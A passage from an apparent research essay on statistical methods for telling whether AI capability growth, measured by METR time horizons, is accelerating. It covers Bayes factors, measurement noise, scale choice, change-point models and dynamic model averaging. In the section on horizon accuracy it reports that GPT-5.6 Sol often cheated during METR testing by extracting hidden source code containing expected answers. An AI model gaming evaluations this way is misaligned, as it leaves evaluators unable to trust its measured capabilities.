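| 26 | 7 | 2.3 doublings a year | 13 |

In the first row, the best straight line is typically only 8% away from the true curve, which is hard to see through a scatter of 50%. Fitting a curvature to pure noise raises the log-likelihood by 0.5 on average, about twice as much as the real acceleration adds. Even if a forecaster had named the exact curvature in advance, which would remove the penalty for flexibility, the log Bayes factor for acceleration would have a mean of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.72. It would favour the straight line in 36% of such records.

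The second row roughly matches METR's history. METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024, a difference of about 2.3 doublings a year. A log-likelihood gain of 13 makes the data 440,000 times as probable under the quadratic, far more than the usual penalties for flexibility could offset.

A longer record helps much more than a denser one. Measuring twice as many AI systems over the same three years doubles the gain. Extending the record to six years multiplies it by 32, from 0.26 to 8.3, if the acceleration and the pace of releases stay constant.

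### The scatter in METR's own data

The scatter of 0.6 is realistic. In January 2026, METR published a table of seven AI systems' horizons on its revised task suite, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A straight line fitted to the log horizons against release date has a slope of 2.6 doublings a year and leaves a residual scatter of 0.60.

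Seven points determine the scatter only to within about 30%, and the gain depends on the square of the scatter. The scatter around a separate line through the five AI systems from 2025 is about 0.3. With that value, the gain in the first row of the table rises to about 1, which corresponds to a factor of 2.7.

If the scatter is 0.6, a quadratic through the seven horizons has a log-likelihood 1.1 higher than the line's. Twice that gain is 2.2, which is below the 2.7 required by a one-sided test at the 5% level. Even this weak evidence depends on two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI released eight months apart and that have almost the same horizon. The gain falls to 0.2 if the later version is left out, and the best-fitting curve bends slightly downward if the earlier one is left out instead.

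### A bend or a smooth acceleration?

The long record is strong evidence against a straight line, but it supports many different curves. Suppose the growth rate really jumped by 2.3 doublings a year after five of the seven years, then stayed constant. With 26 evenly spaced AI systems and a scatter of 0.6, the candidates improve on a straight line by the following amounts.

| Trend model | Gain in log-likelihood |
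|---|---|
| Piecewise linear, with the correct break date | 26.5 |
| Power law with an exponent of 5 | 25.3 |
| Quadratic | 20.3 |

The quadratic bends too evenly to follow a late break, so a forecaster could probably rule it out. The power law stays nearly flat for years and then turns upward, so it fits only 1.2 log units worse than the true trend, a factor of about three. The piecewise line could lose more than that because nobody knew the break date in advance. Yet one year after the last observation, the power law predicts a horizon 11 times as long as the true trend does.

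The reverse case is just as hard. If growth had accelerated smoothly along the quadratic with a gain of 13, a piecewise line with a break at the midpoint would recover 15/16 of that gain, falling only 0.8 short.

### Why the number of AI systems overstates the evidence

The formula assumes that each AI system's deviation from the trend is independent. But METR gives every AI system the same tasks, so a wrong estimate of how long a task takes humans affects many horizons at once. An error that shifts all the log horizons equally doesn't affect the comparison, because it moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. But an error shared only by AI systems of similar ability, which usually also have similar release dates, can create a bump that looks like a change in growth.

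A handful of tasks can have this effect. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading horizons of 2025 moved through the one-to-four-hour range, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. As a rough illustration, suppose the 26 AI systems form groups of about four neighbours whose deviations have a correlation of 0.5. The gain then shrinks by a factor of 2.5, from 13 to 5.2.

AI systems from the same developer are also related, since they often share data and training methods, and sometimes an underlying network. Of the 12 AI systems in METR's January table of old and new estimates, 11 come from OpenAI or Anthropic. An unusual strength in one product line can therefore appear as several successive points above the trend.

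Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. METR's time horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%), a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 systems. Costa calculates that the record is as concentrated as one with 1.85 equally represented sources. He chose the sample for a particular analysis, so the percentages do not describe all research on AI progress. But his conclusion that 52 measurements from one set of tasks are not 52 independent replications applies to any trend fitted to METR's data.

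Trend lines usually include only the AI systems that set a record when they came out, which biases the data upward because a lucky measurement makes a record more likely. If two equally capable systems have independent errors of 0.5 doublings, the higher of the two measurements exceeds the truth by 22% on average. With ten such systems, the highest exceeds it by 70%. As more developers compete at the frontier, records could therefore rise by about half a doubling without real progress. The bias is smaller when more of the error comes from tasks the systems share, because shared errors do not change the ranking.

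METR also has to choose which AI systems to measure. It warns that its tracker is not a complete record of the most capable ones, and a copy from August 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a horizon.

Unreleased AI systems raise the same problem. METR reported in November 2026 that progress on Anthropic's own capability index had sped up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8, and reports that Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 did not include the newest unreleased systems. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released systems alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased systems rule this out. These systems may well strengthen the case for acceleration, but a few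 related systems from one developer are weak evidence about the shape of the curve. The latest growth would also look faster if the analysis dated the unreleased systems by when Anthropic finished them and the others by when they were released to the public.

### Finished horizons or individual task runs

Some forecasters fit a curve to existing horizon estimates, while others, such as Moss, start from results on individual tasks. The simplest curve fit gives every estimate the same weight, even though some are much less certain than others. METR's January table gives a 95% interval of 74 to 201 minutes for o3 and 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the second interval is about one and a half times as wide as the first.

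An analysis of task runs keeps this information but makes the data set look much larger than it is. Although 26 AI systems produce about 36,000 results with six attempts at each of 228 tasks, repeated attempts by the same system at the same task tend to have the same outcome. Fithian and Drew Nguyen found that all the attempts had the same outcome for 83% of the pairs of AI system and task, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent.

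Treating copies as new evidence quickly inflates a Bayes factor. If one set of results favours acceleration by a factor of 1.6, counting eight identical copies as independent raises the factor to 43. Nguyen and Fithian avoid this by estimating a correlation between attempts. They also give each task its own difficulty, part of which it shares with similar tasks.

A trend analysis also needs a term for how far each AI system deviates from the trend. Without it, every system's ability has to lie exactly on the curve, so thousands of results determine the curve very precisely, and one system's peculiarities look like evidence of a bend. Including the term means that the number of systems limits the evidence again. If the total scatter is 0.6 doublings and measurement error alone would produce 0.5, real differences between systems alone would produce about 0.33, because the squares of the two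 parts add up to the square of the total. Perfect measurement would then raise the gain over three years from 0.26 to only about 0.85.

### Five imaginary observations against fifteen real ones

With so few real observations, the imaginary ones used to build an expected-posterior prior have a large influence. A logistic curve with a ceiling has four parameters, and the unknown scatter is a fifth. Its minimal training sample therefore has at least five observations, and even five don't give the ceiling a proper prior. The line and the quadratic then use the same training sample.

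Five imaginary observations can carry half as much information about curvature as 15 real ones, although they are only a third as many. Points at the ends and in the middle of a record are the most informative about curvature, and a small, evenly spaced sample has a larger share of its points there.

The table gives the Bayes factor for a quadratic over a line with 15 real observations and a known scatter. A straight line generates the five imaginary observations.

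| Gain from the best-fitting quadratic | Imaginary dates cover the whole record | Imaginary dates cover the middle half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| 13 | 14,000 | 45,000 |

Moving the imaginary dates inward makes them less informative about curvature, so the prior on c becomes four times as wide. When the gain is 13, the data overwhelmingly favour the quadratic under both choices of dates. When it is 2, they mildly favour acceleration under one choice and very slightly favour the straight line under the other. Weakening the imaginary data so that all five points together count as one observation lowers the 2.2 to 1.5. A forecaster with a short record should therefore report results for several reasonable sets of imaginary dates.

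### How accurate are the horizons?

The January 2026 revision of METR's task suite increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, because the estimated time horizons of older AI systems went down while those of newer ones went up. The estimates for the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. Most of the change came from the tasks and from random variation between runs, and METR considers the new suite an improvement.

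The human task times used to calculate the horizons are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Measured times are much rarer for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, people had completed only 5 under timed conditions. Where METR could compare its estimates with measured times, it found that 80% were within a factor of four.

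This noise inflates the horizons of the most capable AI systems, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too high. METR estimated the size of the effect by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, along with the effects of two other changes.

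| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7.6 hours |
| The same correction, private tasks only | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, better performance on easy tasks counterintuitively produces a shorter horizon. A steep success curve assigns almost no probability to failures on very easy tasks, so when an AI system fails some of them, the fitted curve becomes flatter and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Counting those failures as successes lets the curve steepen again.

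METR stresses that the noise correction is very uncertain, and most of its alternatives stayed within the published interval. But the errors mainly affect the newest AI systems, so they can bend the end of the trend. The noise in human times had little effect on 50% horizons for systems before Claude Opus 4.5. In March 2026, METR also fixed a mistake in its fitting procedure that had tended to overstate the abilities of strong AI systems and understate those of weak ones. The fix lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

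METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured on the task suite it introduced in January. The Decoder reports that only five tasks in the suite are that long, and METR says none is longer than 30 hours. In that range, the scoring rules can affect the estimated horizon more than a year of progress does. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the AI system often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

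| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, more than a year of growth even at the rate since 2024. Suppose 15 AI systems lie exactly on a straight line over three years, and the last has a horizon of 11.3 hours. Changing that horizon to 270 hours gives a quadratic a gain of 6.5 over the line, 25 times the gain from the real acceleration in the three-year example.

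The longer tasks that METR added in November should raise the 16-hour limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks cost more to time, so a suite with more of them may have to rely even more on estimates. The new open-ended tasks also make the choice of tasks more important, because progress on them may not follow the coding trend. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

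### Acceleration depends on the scale

Even perfect measurements would leave the choice of scale. If y is one measure of capability, any increasing function z = φ(y) ranks the AI systems in the same order. Their curvatures over time differ:

z″ = φ′(y) y″ + φ″(y) (y′)².

When y grows linearly, the first term is zero, but the second is zero only if φ is also linear. Changing the scale can therefore turn steady growth into acceleration, or vice versa.

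Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI systems and compared this with how long it takes humans. Difficulty rises roughly in a straight line with the log of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A slight improvement in an AI system can therefore raise its time horizon from a few minutes to half an hour.

Suppose difficulty rises a quarter as fast per doubling in this range as elsewhere, and ability improves at a steady pace that produces two doublings a year outside it. The horizon would go from 2 to 30 minutes in six months instead of two years. A trend model fitted to the horizon would show a burst of growth, although ability kept improving at the same pace.

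METR's published horizons probably contain less of this distortion than one might expect. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the log of human time, so its estimates rise through the flat range at the normal pace. Nguyen and Fithian's own estimates of AI ability, once rescaled, matched METR's log horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The published trend may therefore measure ability well but express it misleadingly in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and for the strongest AI systems their success curves nearly match those from the linear assumption. But they warn that the pattern may not continue for longer tasks. If difficulty rises faster with each doubling of human time beyond 30 hours, horizon growth could slow while ability keeps improving at the same rate.

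Changing the test suite can also stretch the scale. Costa compared the old and new horizons of seven AI systems and found that one doubling on the original suite corresponds to 1.2 doublings on the revised one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Joining old estimates for early systems to new estimates for later ones could therefore add a bend to the trend where the suites meet. A steady two doublings a year would appear to speed up to 2.4. METR built such a joined series because it had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The joined series had the same overall doubling time as before but was slightly less straight. Seven systems are too few to measure the stretch well, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems tested on both suites.

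The ECI also depends on a choice of scale, because it assumes that every benchmark score follows a logistic curve. Costa illustrates how much such a choice can matter by comparing six AI systems' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. After a logistic transformation of the scores, one unit on the old test corresponds to 0.98 units on the new one, compared with 1.31 for raw percentages and 1.98 for logarithms. The two tests also differ in content, so this comparison cannot establish which scale is right.

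Both the ECI and the time horizon show faster growth from about 2024, which seems to corroborate the change. A critic of both measures has suggested that the tests could be responsible for the faster growth. METR's shortest tasks consist of single actions, while longer ones require many in a row. An AI system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 30-step task 21% of the time, and raising its accuracy per step to 98% raises that to 55%. A small improvement in ability thus produces a much larger jump in scores on long tasks. The benchmarks in the ECI also shifted around 2024 towards mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where newer AI systems are particularly strong.

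The ECI's formula allows some benchmarks to respond more sharply than others, which should absorb part of this effect, but it can absorb all of it only if every benchmark follows the same logistic shape. The critic's explanation is unproven, but it weakens the case for counting the two series as independent evidence.

Using training computation instead of dates as the horizontal axis would help to separate faster spending from faster progress. But only seven of the 62 AI systems in Costa's record have both a published estimate of training computation and a METR horizon. None of the 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, has a METR horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed systems have no computation estimate.

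Forecasters can avoid some of the ambiguity by predicting concrete results, such as the share of a fixed set of week-long tasks that an AI system will complete by a given date. Such a prediction does not depend on how the capability axis is labeled. The choice of scale still affects the prior, because a trend that looks simple on one scale, and so seems to deserve a high prior probability, may look contrived on another.

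## What happens when the trend itself changes?

If the growth rate jumps once and then stays constant, the comparison can still favor a smoothly accelerating curve, which will then forecast far too much growth. Statisticians have several methods for data like these, but with a record as short as that of AI progress, each one either needs more observations than there are or discards much of the older evidence. None of them gives the probability of the next change, which forecasters have to estimate from what they know about the causes of AI progress.

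### Noise, breaks and drift

Data are non-stationary, in the sense that matters here, when the process that generates them changes over time. Let y be the log horizon in doublings and b the growth rate in doublings a year. Three cases can look alike in a short record:

- The trend is steady. The observations scatter around a straight line, and b never changes.
- The trend has a break. The growth rate is b₁ until some date τ and b₂ afterwards.
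- The growth rate drifts. It takes a small random step in every period, so that bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + wₜ, where the steps wₜ have variance W.

The growth rate also changes in a quadratic or hyperbolic trend, but it follows a fixed rule, so past acceleration implies future acceleration. After a break or a random step in the growth rate, the best forecast is that growth continues at its latest rate.

### Three starting dates, three doubling times

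In METR's January 2026 results, the estimated doubling time is shorter when the record starts later. It is about 196 days for the record since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. Steady growth would produce similar estimates whatever the starting date. If growth continues from the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon would reach one month in February 2028 at the 196-day rate, June 2027 at the 131-day rate and January 2027 at the 89-day rate.

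The latest figure is also the least certain, because METR gives no interval for it and the doubling time for the same period was 109 days on the older task suite.

A single jump in the growth rate can produce this whole pattern. If a share f of an evenly spaced record falls after the jump, the slope of the best-fitting straight line is

b₁ + (b₂ − b₁)(3f² − 2f³).

Suppose growth jumped from 1.5 to 4 doublings a year two years before the end of the record. The table compares this with a growth rate that rises smoothly by 38% a year and ends at 5.3 doublings a year.

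| Length of record | METR's nearest figure | One jump | Smooth rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 196 days | 183 days | 188 days |
| 3 years | 131 days | 109 days | 109 days |
| 2 years | 89 days | 91 days | 94 days |

The two invented histories give almost the same doubling times, but in the following year the horizon grows 16-fold after the jump and 76-fold under the smooth rise. In the first history, the 109-day doubling time averages two growth rates, and the horizon never grew at that pace.

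### How a smooth curve imitates a break

Suppose growth rises from 2 to 4 doublings a year halfway through a four-year record, then stays at 4. The record contains 20 evenly spaced AI systems with a scatter of 0.6 doublings. The table shows how well each trend model fits on average, excluding any gain from fitting noise. The last two columns show each model's forecast divided by the true horizon.

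| Trend model | Gain in log-likelihood over a line | Gain after BIC's penalty | Forecast after one year | Forecast after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Quadratic | 8.7 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 15 |
| Hyperbola | 8.4 | 6.9 | 11 | about 2,100 |
| Line with a break | 9.3 | 6.3 | 1 | 1 |

If we compare only the line, the quadratic and the hyperbola, acceleration is favored over the line by a factor of thousands. The quadratic stays within 30% of the true horizon throughout the record, but its growth rate is still rising at the end. The best-fitting hyperbola has a singularity five years after the last observation, although the true process has none.

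Adding the broken line to the list does not solve the problem. It has two more parameters than the straight line, while each curve has one more. BIC therefore ranks the broken line last of the three, even though it is the true model, and makes the quadratic about 2.5 times as probable as the broken line.

More data correct this slowly, because the quadratic's curvature can change to fit each new AI system. After another year of steady growth and five more systems, the broken line's advantage in fit over the quadratic grows from 0.6 to 1.6 log units. After two more years and ten more systems, it is 3.7 log units, or a factor of about 40.

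The candidate models therefore need to include a broken line, even if no theory predicts a break. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* included only smooth trends, although its author thought that a line with a break around the release of o1 would visually fit METR's original graphs better than a plain line.

### Change-point models

A change-point model treats the number of breaks and their dates as unknowns. In *Bayesian Loss-based Approach to Change Point Analysis*, Hinoveanu, Leisen and Villa (2017) derive a default prior for the position of a single break. They base it on the loss from excluding the correct position, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence to the nearest alternative. Moving the break by one observation gives the same divergence wherever the break is, so each of the n − 1 possible positions in a series of n observations gets probability 1/(n − 1).

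Their derivation assumes independent observations with one distribution before the break and another after it. In a trend, moving the point where the slope changes affects every later prediction, so the argument does not apply directly. But Hinoveanu and colleagues note that earlier work on breaks in regression had derived the same uniform prior in a different way.

A prior on the break's location that is uniform over observations gives more weight to periods with many releases. METR's January table has seven AI systems from March 2023 to November 2025, five of them from 2025. Four of the six gaps between systems therefore fall in the last nine months of that period, which get 67% of the prior probability. A prior uniform over dates would give those months 28%. A forecaster who thinks breaks come from events in the world should put the prior on dates, because a busy release schedule does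 not by itself make a break more likely.

The number of breaks needs a prior as well. With 26 AI systems, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, ways to place any number of breaks. Giving them all equal probability would imply 12.5 breaks on average and almost rule out a straight line. Casella, Moreno and Girón (2007), in *Objective Bayesian Model Selection*, instead give every number of breaks the same probability, then divide it equally among the possible positions. This is better, but it still gives half the probability to 13 or more breaks and only 4% to none. For AI trends, allowing only zero, one or two breaks would be more sensible.

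Even with a long record, it may not be possible to date a break precisely. Casella and colleagues analysed 100 years of flow measurements from the Nile, where the consensus is that a change occurred in 1898. Their method gave about a third of the probability to each of three dates within a span of three years, and 0.6% to a model with two breaks. By comparison, METR's January table covers less than three years in total.

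### Data on each side of the break

With flat priors, a training sample needs observations from both sides of a break. The smallest sample has two observations on each side if the mean and variance of normal data both change, and three on each side if a trend's level, slope and scatter all change.

When some observations are more informative than others, one of Berger and Pericchi's schemes builds a training sample by drawing real observations at random until every model has a proper posterior. The number of observations needed depends on how recent the break is. The table shows the average size of the training sample for 26 AI systems, assuming a known scatter and a given break date.

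| Systems after the break | Only the slope changes | Level and slope both change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 |

If only two systems come after the break, testing for a change in both level and slope is impossible, because both systems have to go into the training sample. Using imaginary data as the training sample leaves both systems available for the test.

BIC needs no training data, and Epoch AI used it to choose between a straight line and a broken one. But its usual penalty does not suit models with an unknown break date. *An Improved Bayesian Information Criterion for Multiple Change-Point Models* (Hannart and Naveau, 2012) calls the choice of a suitable criterion an open problem and proposes a modified BIC. *On Marginal Likelihood Computation in Change-Point Models* (Bauwens and Rombouts, 2009) stresses that forecasters need the right number of breaks. An extra break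 near the end of a record leaves only a few points for estimating the current growth rate.

Ho and colleagues tested how well fitting a broken line detects acceleration in simulated benchmark scores. Their procedure estimates the break date and raises an alarm if the slope afterwards is at least a chosen multiple of the slope before. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months when all AI systems sped up. But it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without acceleration, and this rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of observation.

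An alarm is therefore weak evidence of acceleration. Even if the procedure caught every real acceleration, a false-alarm rate of 38% would limit the Bayes factor from an alarm to 1/0.38, or about 2.6. On the real scores, Ho and colleagues estimated a break in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of their threshold of 2. They recommend using the procedure to flag possible accelerations and then checking other evidence.

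### A growth rate that drifts

A local-trend model, the simplest state-space model for this problem, has no break date. It assumes that

yₜ = μₜ + εₜ, μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + bₜ, bₜ₊₁ = bₜ + wₜ,

where μₜ is the true log horizon and εₜ is the scatter. When W is zero, this is a straight line. When W is positive, the estimate of today's growth rate depends mostly on recent AI systems, and the forecast is a straight line at that rate with an interval that widens quickly.

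If W is the variance of the change in growth rate over one year, drift in that rate adds about Wh³/3 to the variance of a forecast h years ahead. With W = 1, the standard deviation from drift alone is 0.58 doublings after one year and 3 doublings after three years. Three doublings is a factor of eight in either direction.

A short record provides very little information about W. Suppose the growth rate rose by a total of 2.3 doublings per year between the start and end of a four-year record, and we could measure this change exactly. The most likely value of W would be 1.3, but a 90% interval would run from 0.3 to more than 300, because there is only one change to learn from. The prior on W would largely determine the width of the forecast.

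Many economists avoid specifying W by using a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Before each new observation, they divide the variance of the parameter estimates by λ, which gives older data less influence. *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting* (2019) explains that setting λ = 1 makes the parameters constant. *Dynamic Model Averaging for Practitioners in Economics and Finance* (2016) notes that lower values make the model more adaptable but increase the variance of its predictions.

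If each observation has λ times the weight of the next newer one, the model's effective memory is about 1/(1 − λ) observations. At λ = 0.99, the memory is about 100 observations. In a record of 26 AI systems, the oldest would then have 78% of the newest one's weight, and the fit would barely respond to a break in the trend. At λ = 0.8, the memory is about five systems. For 26 systems spread evenly over seven years, with a scatter of 0.6 doublings, the standard error of a steady growth rate is 0.06 doublings a year. Using only the last five systems raises the standard error to 0.7, so a three-year forecast is uncertain by about two doublings even without further drift.

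### Letting old comparisons fade

Dynamic model averaging, which Adrian Raftery, Miroslav Kárný and Pavel Ettler introduced in 2010, applies the same idea to the models' probabilities. *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window* (2014) describes the updating in two steps. Before a new observation, the forecaster raises each model's probability to a power α and rescales the results to add up to one:

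wₖ(predicted) = wₖ^α / Σⱼ wⱼ^α.

After the observation, the forecaster multiplies each model's predicted weight by the probability density the model gave to the observed value, then rescales the weights again. With α = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian model averaging, while with a lower α, old evidence counts for less over time. If earlier data favoured acceleration by 20 to one, their contribution to the odds falls after ten more observations to 15 to one at α = 0.99, the usual default, and to 1.4 to one at α = 0.8.

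Fading also limits overconfidence. In the earlier coin example, where each toss multiplied or divided the odds between two equally wrong models by 1.5, the odds at α = 0.8 can never exceed 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to one, however long the series. The same limit applies when one model really is better by a factor of 1.5 on every observation, so fading also prevents the forecaster from reaching strong conclusions that are justified.

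Experiments have not identified a single best value of α. *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025) found that very strong forgetting predicted well on two highly non-stationary data sets, but only about as well as a competing method with firmer guarantees. On three other data sets, other methods predicted better than strong forgetting. The paper also notes that strong forgetting resembles a sliding window and loses many of the statistical properties of ordinary model averaging.

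Another option is to include breaks in the candidate models. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reviews one such method, which allows breaks in a regression's intercept and error variance. For AI trends, the method would also have to allow breaks in the slope.

### Testing only on later data

The hindsight in leave-one-out scores matters most after a break, because the later AI systems reveal the new growth rate. To avoid it, Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, fit each model to the first i observations, score its prediction of the next M, and repeat with a larger i:

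ELPD_LFO = Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ₊₁, …, yᵢ₊ₘ | y₁, …, yᵢ), for i from L to N − M.

L is the smallest number of observations from which the analyst is willing to forecast. With L = 0 and M = 1, the sum is exactly the log marginal likelihood. A larger L drops the first predictions, which depend most on the prior. In the four-point example, the Bayes factor for steady growth was 6.6. Setting L = 2 leaves only the predictions for years three and four, and the ratio falls to 3.6.

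Bürkner and colleagues save computing time by reusing one fit for several steps. They reweight its parameter draws by how well each predicts the added observations, and refit only when a few draws carry most of the weight. Their simulations had 200 observations and L = 25. With a few dozen AI systems, refitting every time is practical, and the main limitation is the small number of tests. METR's seven systems from January, with L = 4 and M = 1, allow three tests. A record of 26 systems with L = 10 and M = 4 allows 13, but only four of those don't overlap with one another.

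Epoch AI's expanding-window test works the same way but uses average errors instead of log densities. It reduces hindsight, but a record with one break provides only one test of how well a method handles breaks.

### Imaginary data from a regime that has ended

Expected-posterior priors draw all their imaginary data from one distribution, m*. A fixed trend is the natural choice for m*, but it makes large breaks improbable under the prior. In the earlier example, a straight line generates three imaginary observations, at the start, middle and end of six years, with a scatter of 0.5 in natural-log units. If the broken line has its break at the midpoint, its change of slope has a normal prior with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.83 doublings a year. METR's growth rates since 2019 and since 2024 differ by 2.3 doublings a year, and the prior probability of a change at least that large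 in either direction is only 0.6%.

The width of 0.83 comes from the scatter of the observations and the spacing of the imaginary dates. More accurate tests would make it narrower, even though they would not make breakthroughs any smaller. The forecaster could let m* contain breaks, but would then have to specify their size and frequency. Compatible priors likewise require the forecaster to supply a single opinion about growth, which they then apply across the candidates.

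Past breaks offer little help with the next one. Suppose breaks occur at random at a constant average rate, and the forecaster has seen exactly one in seven years. Three common default priors on that rate give these chances of at least one more break within two years:

| Prior on the rate of breaks | Chance of a break within two years |
|---|---|
| Flat in the logarithm of the rate | 22% |
| Jeffreys prior | 31% |
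| Flat in the rate | 40% |

The calculation also assumes that the causes of breaks will be as common in the future as they were in the past. If a break raises or lowers the growth rate by 2.3 doublings a year halfway through the two years, the final horizon will be about five times longer or shorter.

### Grounds for expecting the next break

The best-documented driver of the recent change is the training used for reasoning systems. Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning systems support this explanation. A forecast from data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year, and Ho and colleagues report that every system that advanced the frontier in their data after October 2024 was a reasoning system. But their estimated break comes five months before the first reasoning system. Epoch AI adds that, at about the same time, developers also began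 using more computing power to run their systems and more reinforcement learning to train them. The trend data cannot separate these causes.

The cause matters for the forecast because, as Hilton argued, the boost from reinforcement learning may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicted on similar grounds that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, METR reported faster progress at Anthropic, which is evidence against a slowdown by then, at least at that company, but the prediction also covered 2027.

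Computing power gives a more definite basis for a prior on the size of a slowdown. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability grew by 0.55 units a year, and that better algorithms alone would have contributed about 0.3 if computing power had stayed constant. By their conversion to time horizons, the rate would fall from 2.9 to 1.6 doublings a year if computing power stopped growing. The estimate for algorithms is rough, since it is based on just three families of AI systems and could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units. It may also be too high, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms.

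The 2026 training pauses require a different kind of prior. A pause shifts the curve to the right without necessarily changing the growth rate afterwards. At a doubling time of 89 days, a one-month delay lowers the horizon by 0.34 doublings, or 21%, which is well within the scatter. A six-month delay would lower it by two doublings, and a trend model that allows only the slope to break would fit this shift as slower growth. If one developer pauses while its rivals continue, the frontier trend may not shift at all.

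AI-assisted research could raise the growth rate repeatedly, which would make a smooth accelerating curve more realistic than a single break. METR and the economists Imas and Garicano disagree about how much AI assistance has contributed so far. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the most relevant leading indicator of sudden jumps in capability is how much AI systems accelerate AI research. They recommend that AI companies measure this acceleration in a standard way, and suggest that planners revise any assumption of slow progress if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

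Forecasters can use such conditions to set the probability of a break before one appears in the trend data. Suppose the horizon now doubles 4 times a year, and a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a year from now a limit on computing power will halve that rate, a 15% chance that automated research will raise it to 6, and a 45% chance that it will stay the same. Over two years, the horizon would then double 6, 10 or 8 times respectively, a 16-fold difference between the slowest and fastest cases. Comparing a straight line, a broken line and a local trend fitted to today's record would have no bearing on the 40% or the 15%, even if all three gave the same current rate of 4.
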